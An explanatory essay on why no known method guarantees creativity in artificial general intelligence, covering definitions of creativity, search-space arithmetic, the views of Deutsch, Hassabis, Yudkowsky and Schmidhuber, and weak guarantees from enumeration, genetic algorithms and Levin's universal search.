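# Creativity in artificial general intelligence and why no known method guarantees it

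## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess. Creativity means producing things that are both new and valuable, such as scientific theories or jokes. Many researchers think creativity is the part of general intelligence that nobody knows how to build on purpose. The physicist David Deutsch and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, have both pointed to it as a gap. Programs already produce new and valuable things. The problem is that nobody can prove in advance that an AGI built by a given method will be creative.

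*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Researchers still disagree about what it means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's 2018 charter, discussed in Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test, and AGI Society's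 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that no generally accepted test exists.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists have defined creativity by novelty and value since the 1950s. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave this definition its settled name in a 2012 article, *The Standard Definition of Creativity*. *Creativity in AI*, a 2024 survey by Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, cites a list of more than 100 proposed definitions. The main objections to the standard definition that it collects are that one of the two conditions should be dropped or that a third should be added.

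Most theorists keep the value condition because, without it, original nonsense such as a random string of letters would count as creative. Value here means effectiveness for some purpose, even a wicked one, so a person can be creative in designing instruments of torture. Value also depends on who is judging and when, as with Van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime. Partly for these reasons, a few theorists would drop the value condition, and the psychologist Robert Weisberg defines creativity as intentional novelty. A less drastic response is to keep the condition and require anyone who calls an output creative to state their standards of value and novelty.

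The proposed additions mostly concern how the thing came about. The philosopher Berys Gaut, whose examples Ismayilzada and colleagues repeat, notes that movements of the earth's crust produce valuable and sometimes original diamonds, yet hardly anyone would call the crust creative. Someone who knocks over a set of paints and accidentally makes a beautiful picture on a canvas has not been creative either. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) reports general agreement that an approach is not creative if it depends centrally on guessing, luck, a random process or brute force.

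These conditions make sense for deciding who deserves credit. For the question of guarantees, it is simpler to leave them out and define creative output as something both new and valuable, each by a stated standard. This definition is easier for machines to meet, because a method can succeed by luck or brute force. If no method guarantees creative output even under this definition, none will under a definition that adds conditions.

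Novelty needs a standard too, since a thing may be new to its maker and old to everyone else. Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl's remark is still an imaginative one. Boden, a cognitive scientist whose terms most of the field has adopted, calls an idea like the girl's psychologically creative, and calls it historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. The plainer names are personal and historical novelty. Historical novelty is the special case: whatever is new to the world is also new to its maker. (Personal novelty is harder to establish for a program trained on a large share of everything people have written than for the girl, since somebody would have to show that the idea was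 missing from the training text.)

Boden also separates three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- **Combining** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, the first elected mayor of London and a well-known lover of newts, with a newt's crest and tail.
- **Exploring** finds a new point within an accepted style, as when someone writes a limerick that nobody has written before but that obeys all the rules for limericks.
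- **Transforming** changes the rules of the style, so that ideas become possible which the old rules excluded. A writer who gives up the limerick's rhymes for blank verse is doing this in a small way.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, thought combination the hardest of the three for a computer, though one might expect it to be the easiest. She wrote that a computer can combine stored concepts endlessly, but that it is hard to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are interesting. She attributed this difficulty to a lack of world knowledge, and language models have since acquired a great deal of that knowledge. Her distinction between producing combinations and judging them has held up better than this explanation.

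### Search spaces, generators and evaluators

The generator is the part of a system that proposes candidates. The evaluator is the person, program or test that decides whether a candidate is good. Boden describes art programs that produce a batch of coloured images by making random changes to their own rules. A person picks the most pleasing images, and the program breeds the next batch from those. The program is the generator and the person is the evaluator.

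Generating and evaluating can also overlap. JAPE, a program from the 1990s, writes punning riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." The results are recognisably jokes, though not very funny. JAPE's programmers gave it rules that define which words suit each type of riddle, so the generator already does much of the evaluating.

A search space is the set of all candidates that a process could in principle produce or examine. Search spaces grow very fast as the candidates get longer. Using only 26 letters and a space, there are 27^100, or about 10^143, possible texts of exactly 100 characters, which is roughly one sentence. A machine that had examined a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than 10^36.

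Almost none of these texts are worth reading. *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs* (Ventura and Brown, 2024) uses the density of a space, which is the number of good candidates divided by the number of all candidates. The Scrabble dictionary lists 1,340 of the 26^3 = 17,576 three-letter strings, so a random three-letter string is a word 7.6% of the time. For five letters, there are 12,972 words among 11,881,376 strings, a density of about 0.1%.

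The same word count gives a rough estimate for the 100-character case. The probability that a random block of six characters is a five-letter word followed by a space is 12,972/27^6, or about 1 in 30,000. Sixteen such blocks in a row would fill 96 of the 100 characters, and the probability of that is below 1 in 10^71. Allowing words of other lengths raises the probability by many powers of ten, but it remains extremely small. Even a string made entirely of dictionary words may not form a sentence, let alone one anybody would want to read.

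This arithmetic rules out blind search, but not a generator that uses information about the space. People write postcards without first working through the gibberish, and a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text given the text so far, also avoids nearly all of it. So low density alone does not make creative output unattainable. Success depends on how often the generator proposes good candidates, and on whether it ever proposes good ones that nobody has found before.

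How much an evaluator can help depends on the kind of task. A verifiable task is one whose answers a machine can check. The standard example is a formal proof, written in a language precise enough for a program to test every step. An open-ended task, such as choosing a research question or writing a novel, has no mechanical check of success. A verifiable task can have more than one right answer, since a theorem may have dozens of proofs and the checker will accept them all. Checking correctness doesn't establish value, because the checker will also accept valid proofs of trivial statements. Judging whether a theorem was worth proving is still an open-ended task.

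Open-ended tasks also matter to the definition of AGI. Aditi Raghunathan argues in *Visual General Intelligence* (2026) that intelligence involves more than tasks with a single correct answer, and that success in open-ended settings also depends on finding creative ways to satisfy a request. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a well-known test of how efficiently AI systems learn in unfamiliar puzzle environments. On the ARC-AGI-3 version, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation's organisers nonetheless said that a top score does not prove AGI, because closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

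### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the argument that no known method guarantees creativity in an AGI runs as follows.

1. A general intelligence must produce things that are both new and valuable.
2. Such things are rare in spaces too large to search exhaustively.
3. Inspecting a generating process does not in general reveal the properties of its outputs.
4. Nobody has proved of any known method that it delivers such things across domains at a usable cost.

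Premise 1 has a fair amount of support. *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) concludes that any promising vision of AGI would likely be incomplete without creative problem solving, and cites a 2014 list of essential competencies by the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel that includes "conceptual invention". Boden regards creativity as an aspect of human intelligence in general rather than a special faculty. The Lovelace Test, one of the older proposed tests of machine intelligence, tests creativity by requiring a system to originate something that its designers cannot explain by its design.

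Two recent attempts to break general intelligence into measurable parts leave out creativity. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, name ten cognitive faculties. They exclude creativity because judging the quality of an output is subjective and varies by domain, especially when the output has entirely novel features. They would instead test the ingredients of creativity, such as the ability to generate a wide variety of distinct ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues also list ten components. Their closest measure to creativity is a group of fluency tests, one of which measures how quickly a system can produce ideas on a given theme.

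This looks like a problem of measurement more than a disagreement with the premise. Burnell and colleagues mention the view that novelty and quality are general features of intelligent behaviour, which would make premise 1 true almost by definition. The kind of novelty required depends on the definition of AGI. A well-educated adult often has personally new ideas but may never have a historically new one, so an AI could probably meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition with personal novelty alone. Outperforming people at most economically valuable work plausibly takes historical novelty too, because some of that work is research and design.

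The second premise rests on the kind of counting above. It holds for books and most other things in which people value creativity, but not for small spaces. Ventura and Brown count 765 essentially different positions in noughts and crosses, few enough for a computer to go through them all.

The words "in general" matter in premise 3 because Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows only that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. People can still analyse particular programs, and often do. In *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, a 2026 workshop paper, Guerzhoy suspects a practical obstacle even for well-behaved programs. He compares creative programs to SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Good solvers do well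 on some kinds of input and badly on others, and there is no formal understanding of what makes one good. A program whose behaviour also depends on a huge body of past data seems unlikely to be easier to understand. Guerzhoy offers this as a plausible scenario, not a proof, and allows that creative programs may have some convenient structure that avoids the difficulty.

The key word in Premise 4 is "proved". A guarantee is a proved statement that a method will deliver outputs with a stated property, under stated conditions and using stated resources. Guarantees differ considerably in strength. A noughts and crosses player who follows a set of eight ordered rules will never do worse than draw, but the rules are useless for anything else. Exhaustive search applies more broadly. It would eventually find every good 100-character text, provided that an evaluator could recognise one, but it would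 need more computation than anyone could supply. The guarantee in Premise 4 must both apply broadly and require only a practical amount of resources. The premise describes present knowledge, so a single new theorem could overturn it.

If all four premises hold, anyone who builds an AGI by known methods will have no proof that it will be creative. This does not show that machines cannot create, since human beings create things and nobody has such a proof for them either.

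## Why many researchers think creativity is unsolved

The four premises are about proof, but most researchers who call creativity an open problem make a stronger claim, that nobody knows how to build a creative machine even without a proof. David Deutsch made the best-known case for this in 2012, and Demis Hassabis made a related one in 2026. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jürgen Schmidhuber instead see creativity as a product of good search or good learning, which engineers already know how to improve.

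### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation at Oxford, published his argument in the magazine *Aeon*, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries an abridged version. He thinks machines could be creative, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate any physical object to any desired accuracy. Brains are physical objects, so some program can do whatever brains do. But he thought nobody in 2012 was any better at writing that program than Alan Turing would have been.

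Deutsch argues that the program must create explanations. People know that apples fall because spacetime is curved, but they could not have learned this just by watching apples. Deutsch therefore adopts the philosopher Karl Popper's theory of knowledge, in which people guess at an explanation, criticise the guess and keep whatever survives. He uses the calendar as an example. He had seen thousands of dates, all beginning with 19 without exception, so a rule based on those observations alone would have predicted another 19. Deutsch expected the change to 20 because he understood how people count years.

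A statistical learner could also get this right with more data. One that had seen page numbers and account books as well as dates would expect 20 to follow 19. But more data does not remove a problem that Deutsch raises in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities in the light of evidence, only moves probability between guesses already on a list, so something else has to add new ones. A designer could start with a list of every possible guess, but it would be far too large for the program to search exhaustively.

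The argument that creativity is unsolved depends on the claim that programmers cannot specify a creative program's output in advance. Programmers normally know what they want a program to output. For one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, they could write the right answers in a table before writing any code. They cannot do this for a program meant to produce new explanations of dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. To list the acceptable outputs, they would have to create the explanations themselves, and then the program's output would not be new. Deutsch made the general point in 2019 when he said that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that there is no fixed, testable criterion for a successful output.

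He concludes that engineers will have to drop their usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He rejects artificial evolution for a similar reason. Somebody has to judge which of the evolving programs think better, and the judge would need the ability the programs lack.

Deutsch contrasts AGI with chess programs. Every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from focusing the program more narrowly on moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a new game. Deutsch agrees that people search a huge space of ideas when they try to understand something, but he argues that the search has no predetermined objective because people invent and revise their objectives as they go.

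This argument works well against lists of outputs but less well against tests. Nobody can list the proofs of an unproved theorem, but a proof checker will accept one that nobody has seen before. Engineers can therefore train programs to find unknown proofs, and the mathematical results of 2026 show how much this can achieve. A program can also partly test a hypothesis about dark matter by comparing it with the astronomical data, but any number of bad theories fit the same data.

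Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) suggests two ways to measure this. One is the size of the Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit the data about equally well, and the other is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. If such a measure worked, it would provide a testable criterion for good explanations. But no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and the paper still describes replicating the brain's explanation-making system as a key challenge for AGI.

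Deutsch thinks researchers may be missing only a single idea. He argues that humans are creative and apes are not, so the information for creativity must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This inference is weak because those differences produce creativity only in combination with everything that humans and chimpanzees share, and a computer starts with none of it.

In a public conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to September 24, 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed a possible test of general intelligence to the physicist David Deutsch. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. In the version that Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be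 true AGI* quotes, the model could also tell the story of how it did this and why it chose that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence.

Deutsch rejects testable objectives but accepts this test because he thinks human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and the model's story about its reasons is meant to be evidence of such a choice. A model that solved quantum gravity because somebody told it to would have shown less. However, the story might be false. A model trained on the memoirs of physicists could write a plausible account of its reasons whether or not it had any. A correct theory of quantum gravity would also be new and valuable without the story. Deutsch is placing a condition on the process, as theorists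 do when they exclude luck and brute force, so a machine could produce creative output for years without meeting it.

### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, and stresses the "all". At Davos in January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that this includes the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, which he called much harder than solving one, or a theory like general relativity, or a new genre of art. He said the systems of that time were nowhere near this, no matter how many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems they solved.

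Under this definition, premise 1 (that a general intelligence must produce new and valuable things) is automatically true. The definition is also demanding. Kantrowitz suggested that a system able to do all this would count as superintelligent, and Hassabis replied that Einstein and Richard Feynman had done such things with human brains. Those examples show that humans are capable of such work, but hardly any individual has invented a theory of physics. Hassabis therefore sets a much higher standard than Hendrycks and colleagues, whose standard is one well-educated adult.

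Hassabis proposed a test for the definition at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. Observer (2026) reports that he said AGI will coincide with the emergence of "true creativity", which includes formulating the right questions and hypotheses. In what he calls the Einstein test, a system would be trained "with a knowledge cut off at 1911" to see whether it could come up with general relativity (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*, 2026). The quotation dates Einstein's theory to 1950, which must be a mistake. The agency report in HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) gives the same cutoff and the correct date, 1915.

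Some accounts give the cutoff as 1901, which seems to be a second version of the test with a different target. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that Hassabis asked in an October profile in the *Wall Street Journal* whether an AI with the knowledge of 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity. Both versions end the training data four years before the discovery.

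The choice of version affects how hard the test is. By the end of 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A model trained up to that year could read both, while one trained only up to 1901 would have much less help. The 1911 model would still need the idea of curved spacetime and the equations governing the curvature, which is a great deal, but Einstein's papers would have helped it identify the problem.

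Either version of the test avoids arguments about value, because physicists settled the worth of relativity long ago. The test uses personal novelty as a stand-in for historical novelty. It works less well for the ability Hassabis cares about most, which is posing the question in the first place. Testers who ask the model for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity have already posed the question, but if they ask nothing in particular, they may wait a long time for the model to propose such a theory.

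Several groups have tried something like this. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises a report in *Nature* on language models trained only on old texts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on data from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

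Nick Levine and colleagues ran into a different difficulty with a model meant to contain no information from after 1930. Historical documents often carry wrong dates, and digitisation introduces further errors. The model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. A success by such a model would be weak evidence of creativity, because the answer might have been in its training data.

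The failure of Hla's model is also weak evidence. Far less text survives from before 1900 than today's leading models learn from, so his model may have failed because it was a poor language model in general. Researchers can't run the same test on a modern model, because telling it to ignore Einstein's work doesn't remove what it has learned about that work. The single hint about light quanta is hard to interpret too, because a researcher who already knows the answer will notice the one output in many that resembles it.

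Hassabis has meanwhile shortened his forecast for AGI. In January he told Kantrowitz he expected it in five to ten years, and in Delhi he said five to eight. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of his confidence to progress with autonomous agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks.

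In January, Hassabis thought that AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. After speaking to him in June, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that current models would probably fail the Einstein test and that an algorithmic piece was missing. Hassabis's forecast gives a reason to expect a solution soon, but the problem is still open, even if the solution is only two years away.

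### Creativity as skilled search

In his 2008 essay "Lawful Creativity", Yudkowsky argues against the idea that creativity consists in breaking rules and therefore lies beyond any theory. Like the theorists who keep the value condition, he thinks surprise is not enough, since nobody would call a one-in-a-million quantum event creative. He thinks breaking a rule is not enough either. Someone who pours petrol into a horse carriage and sets fire to it has broken a sensible rule about vehicles, but will usually just destroy the carriage. The inventors of the internal combustion engine broke the same rule and produced a vehicle that moved.

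He explains the difference with two rankings. A preference ordering ranks possible solutions by how good they are, and a search ordering ranks them by how early somebody would think of them. A creative surprise is an idea that ranks high in the preference ordering and low in the search ordering. This is close to the standard definition of creativity, with the high preference rank corresponding to value and the low search rank to novelty.

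The search ordering belongs to a particular person, so the surprise does too. Suppose that the best of a thousand designs is the 900th that an ordinary engineer would consider but the third that a brilliant one would. The ordinary engineer is astonished by the design and the brilliant one is not. Surprising solutions, on this account, are what good optimisation looks like to an observer who cannot do it as well. (Yudkowsky's later term "Vingean uncertainty" covers a related point, that people cannot predict exactly what a mind smarter than theirs will do.)

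If this is right, an AGI needs no special creative faculty. A program becomes more creative as it learns to consider good candidates earlier, and it can learn this from experience with similar problems. Language models already do far better than blind search, and more improvements of the same kind would eventually lead them to ideas that no human would have considered in time.

Yudkowsky's account of creativity as search with a good ordering is correct but incomplete, because it does not include a method for getting the ordering right. A perfect ordering would put the best idea first every time, and constructing it would amount to already knowing the answers.

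Yudkowsky and Deutsch also seem to disagree about goals. Yudkowsky holds that every creative solution has to meet some criterion to count as a solution. People do change their aims, as when they stop trying to improve horse carriages and start building engines, but usually to serve a further aim, such as getting to the shops. Even when people change their deepest moral beliefs, the change is progress only by some standard, because without one any new belief would be as good as the old one.

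Deutsch could accept nearly all of this, but he objects that nobody can write the criterion down in advance. A standard that people can apply to an idea once they see it, but cannot state beforehand, would satisfy Yudkowsky but give an engineer nothing to program.

Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has proposed a criterion that an engineer could program. His theory, set out in the 2008 paper "Driven by Compression Progress", is that curious and creative minds get a reward whenever they learn to compress their past experience further. Let L_old be the number of bits a learner needs to store its whole history of observations, using the regularities it knows so far. Let L_new be the number it needs for the same history after it has learned something. The reward is the saving:

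reward = L_old − L_new

Suppose a learner has stored 1,000 measurements of falling objects at 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits. It then finds a law that takes 500 bits to write down and predicts each measurement so closely that 2 bits are enough to correct it. The history now takes 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 bits, and the reward is the 7,500 bits saved. Television static earns no reward, because no law will shorten it. A blank wall soon stops earning any, because the learner can already describe it in a few bits. This pushes the learner towards things it does not yet understand but can learn to understand. Schmidhuber applies the theory to music and jokes as well as to science.

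The proposal meets much of Deutsch's challenge because it sets a fixed, testable objective without requiring anyone to list the discoveries in advance. An engineer can measure the saving from compression without knowing the law that produced it. But compression covers only part of what people value, and a learner could earn large rewards from patterns that nobody else cares about. It could also earn them by rediscovering what everybody knows, because the reward depends on what is new to the learner rather than what is historically new. And rewarding a learner for finding regularities does not specify where it should look for them.

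Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more specific objection in *LLMs can't jump*. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a known rule to a case to get a result, induction derives a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction produces a new hypothesis to explain something. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction in the form of formal proof, but that their structure makes them incapable of abduction. He treats compression as a form of induction and argues that it cannot account for general relativity, because Einstein had so few observations to compress. As a remedy, he proposes physically consistent world models, which are systems that simulate how things behave.

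Scarce data is a problem for the compression theory only if new observations are the only thing to compress. General relativity also united Newton's gravity and special relativity in one theory, and it explained why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, which had been an unexplained coincidence. A defender of Schmidhuber can count both as compression. Zahavy's conclusion that language models are structurally incapable of the jump is also too strong to rest on a single historical case.

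An experiment that 张 describes gives Zahavy some support. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues gave a model data on several simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. They hoped it would work out the law of gravity, but it came up with a different wrong law for each system. A single law would have described the data much more briefly than several did, so the result counts against the assumption that a model trained on examples will find the best compression on its own. It doesn't show what a learner would find if it searched for short descriptions directly.

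### An ingredient or a degree of skill

The two sides disagree about whether creativity is a separate ingredient or a degree of skill in search. Deutsch thinks it is a separate ingredient that no amount of improvement at the tasks programs already perform will produce. If he is right, AI systems should keep getting better at problems people set them but remain poor at finding worthwhile problems for themselves. On Yudkowsky's view, choosing a problem is also a search guided by a criterion, so systems should improve at that too, though perhaps more slowly because the criterion is harder to learn.

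Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved towards the second view during 2026. Early in the year he wrote that AI systems had not yet displayed creativity in a major, transformative way. In October, in *Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026), he cited a tremendous advance in creative-seeming mathematics and a new benchmark called TasteVal. TasteVal defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the human experts did, and the score of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But TasteVal measures only the design and interpretation of experiments. It fixes the research problem in advance, so it doesn't test the ability to pick one, which matters most to Deutsch and Hassabis.

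Other researchers share the view that something is missing. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) endorses the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave at Davos and predicts that nobody will build such a system this decade. Open-endedness researchers, who study processes that endlessly produce new and interesting things, doubt that optimising a fixed objective is enough.

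These researchers disagree about what is missing. Deutsch thinks engineers cannot begin without a better philosophy of knowledge. Hassabis expects large models like today's to be a key component of AGI, along with one or two further breakthroughs, while Zahavy wants models that can simulate the physical world. If any of them is right, nobody can prove that a method will make an AGI creative until somebody identifies the missing ingredient. If Yudkowsky is right instead, builders can make their systems more creative without a new idea, but they still have no proof that the search will find good candidates with the resources they have.

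## What would count as a guarantee

Mathematicians have proved that certain search methods succeed, and some of these proofs cover every problem whose answers a machine can check. Whether such a proof counts as a guarantee of creativity depends on five questions.

1. Which property of the output does the proof cover? An output can be valid, meaning that it meets the formal requirements of the task, and it can also be new or valuable. A proof about a whole stream of outputs may cover breadth, which is how much of the set of valid outputs the method can produce.
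2. For which class of problems does it hold?
3. With what probability does the method succeed?
4. By when, and at what cost? Some proofs give a number of steps. Others show only that the method succeeds in the limit, after some finite point that nobody can date in advance.
5. Who or what judges the output?

A method can do very well on most of these questions and still be useless because nobody wants what it produces. For example, a program can add two random 40-digit numbers and print the sum as an equation. The equation is always correct, and it is almost certainly new to the world because there are nearly 10^80 such pairs. The program takes a tiny fraction of a second, and another program can check the result.

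The claim that no known method guarantees creativity is therefore true, as far as anyone knows, only of strong guarantees. Known methods can meet weak ones, such as success on checkable problems given unlimited time. To meet a strong guarantee, a method would have to produce outputs that are new and valuable by the standards of the people who would use them, in most fields of intellectual work, with high probability and at a cost somebody could pay. Premise 4 of the argument refers to strong guarantees.

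### Trying every candidate

The simplest weak guarantee comes from enumeration, an exhaustive search that tests candidates from shortest to longest. If a solution exists and the checker makes no mistakes, enumeration will find it even in an infinite search space, because every solution has a finite length and so has a place in the list. Achille and Soatto (2026) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that one could prove a theorem by going through all possible proofs without studying any mathematics. But as with the 100-character texts, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

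Enumeration even guarantees creative output in the sense used here. If an unsolved conjecture has a formal proof, enumeration will eventually produce one. The proof will be new if nobody else has found one by then, and valuable if mathematicians cared about the conjecture.

The condition that a solution exists matters because without one the search never stops, and an observer cannot tell a hopeless search from a slow one. *ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) contains a set of problems that illustrate this difficulty. Each problem is an algebraic law, an equation such as x◇y = y◇x, in which ◇ stands for an operation that combines two elements of a set. A set with only one element obeys every law, so the question is whether any larger set obeys this one. For every law in the collection, a machine-checked proof already rules out finite sets with two or more elements, so either the law forces all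 elements to be equal or some infinite set obeys it.

If the law forces all elements to be equal, a systematic search through proofs will eventually confirm it. But if an infinite set obeys the law, the same search may run forever, and somebody has to invent the set and prove that it obeys the law. A computer could list descriptions of infinite sets and proofs about them, but it would succeed only if such a proof exists in the chosen formal system. Xie and colleagues do not expect any uniform procedure to settle every law, because no algorithm can decide in general whether one equation follows from others.

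Even the guaranteed half of the task is hard in practice. Screening programs settled 3,342 of 7,483 suitable laws and left 4,141. Eight configurations of the strongest automated provers then resolved 2.2% of those, and giving each prover twenty times the budget resolved another 0.6%. These figures are low partly because the screening had already removed the easier laws. In a separate test of language models, the best one solved 14% of the problems that required a proof and none that required an infinite set.

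### Evolutionary algorithms

Many search programs make random changes to good candidates instead of going through a list. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, written as strings of 0s and 1s, and scores each one with a fixed formula. In each generation, it recombines some strings, flips a few bits at random, and picks survivors with probability proportional to their scores.

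*Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) proved that the standard genetic algorithm never settles on the best solution. It eventually finds the best string, but random changes then destroy it, and the algorithm keeps finding and losing it forever. If the program also stores a copy of the best string found so far, the probability that the stored string is the best possible one tends to 1 as the number of generations grows.

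The proof relies on the fact that mutation can turn any string into any other. Suppose that a string has l bits, that H of them differ from the best string, and that mutation flips each bit with probability p. The probability of reaching the best string in a single mutation is

p^H × (1 − p)^(l − H)

which is always greater than zero. Every generation therefore has at least some fixed chance of success, and the probability of failing in all of them shrinks towards zero.

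The chance may be extremely small, though. With 100 bits, half of them wrong, and a mutation rate of 1%, the formula gives about 6 × 10^−101. There are only about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, so listing them all would be much quicker than waiting for this one mutation. A genetic algorithm usually does better by accumulating small improvements, but the proof does not depend on such improvements being available, so it gives no useful estimate of when the algorithm will succeed. Rudolph wrote that the result was not of practical interest, since a computer can enumerate a finite space in finite time. His *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* extends the theory to arbitrary spaces, giving conditions for convergence when the algorithm always keeps its best candidate.

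With only a guarantee of convergence, the user also can't know when to stop. The search for a proof can end once a proof checker accepts one, but a high score doesn't show whether a higher one exists. Achille and Soatto raise the same problem for any system that tries to maximise a continuous reward. A program that writes novels would have this problem even if somebody had a reliable formula for scoring novels.

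### Levin's universal search

Enumeration and genetic algorithms search through candidate answers. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method that instead searches through programs that might find an answer. It works on any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as finding two prime numbers whose product is a given number.

Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, set the method out in phases. In phase k, the computer runs every program of up to k bits, and it gives a program of l bits 2^(k − l) steps. It checks whatever the programs produce and stops at the first correct answer. If there is none, it moves on to the next phase, in which every program gets twice as long. Within a phase, each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. (The programs must use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so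 that the shares never add up to more than the whole.)

Suppose the best program for a problem has l bits and needs t steps to produce and check its answer. It gets 1/2^l of the time in each phase, so the phase in which it finishes lasts about 2^l × t steps. The earlier phases together take no longer than this last one. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the total as less than 2^(l+1) × t, using a proof by Ray Solomonoff.

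For a program of 100 bits, the factor 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. If the program alone takes one second to run, the search would take about three trillion times the age of the universe to get the same answer. A 100-bit program is very short, about 12 characters of ordinary text. For a program of 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10^301.

Theorists nonetheless call the method optimal because the factor depends only on the length of the program. As the numbers to factorise get longer, the running times of the best program and Levin's search grow in the same proportion. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought this idea of optimality too abstract.

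Levin doubts that the factor has to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so he suspects that people have a fairly efficient and general way of guessing. Each bit that a programming language wastes doubles the search time, and he thinks brains may use a language that wastes very few. He calls this just a feeling. It is hard to test, because proved theorems show only people's successes, and nobody knows how many short proofs they have missed. Levin's article leaves open the formal question of whether such problems have an algorithm that no other can beat by a factor of ten, even on some infinite subset of cases.

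Past experience can shrink the factor too. Solomonoff proposed in the 1980s that a machine should build new programs out of its solutions to earlier problems, since a program that refers to stored solutions is much shorter than one that spells them out. Achille and Soatto formalize this by proving that the greatest possible speed-up from learning, measured in doublings, equals the number of bits that the training data share with the solution. For example, if past data supply 80 of the 100 bits, 20 bits remain and the factor drops from 10^30 to about a million.

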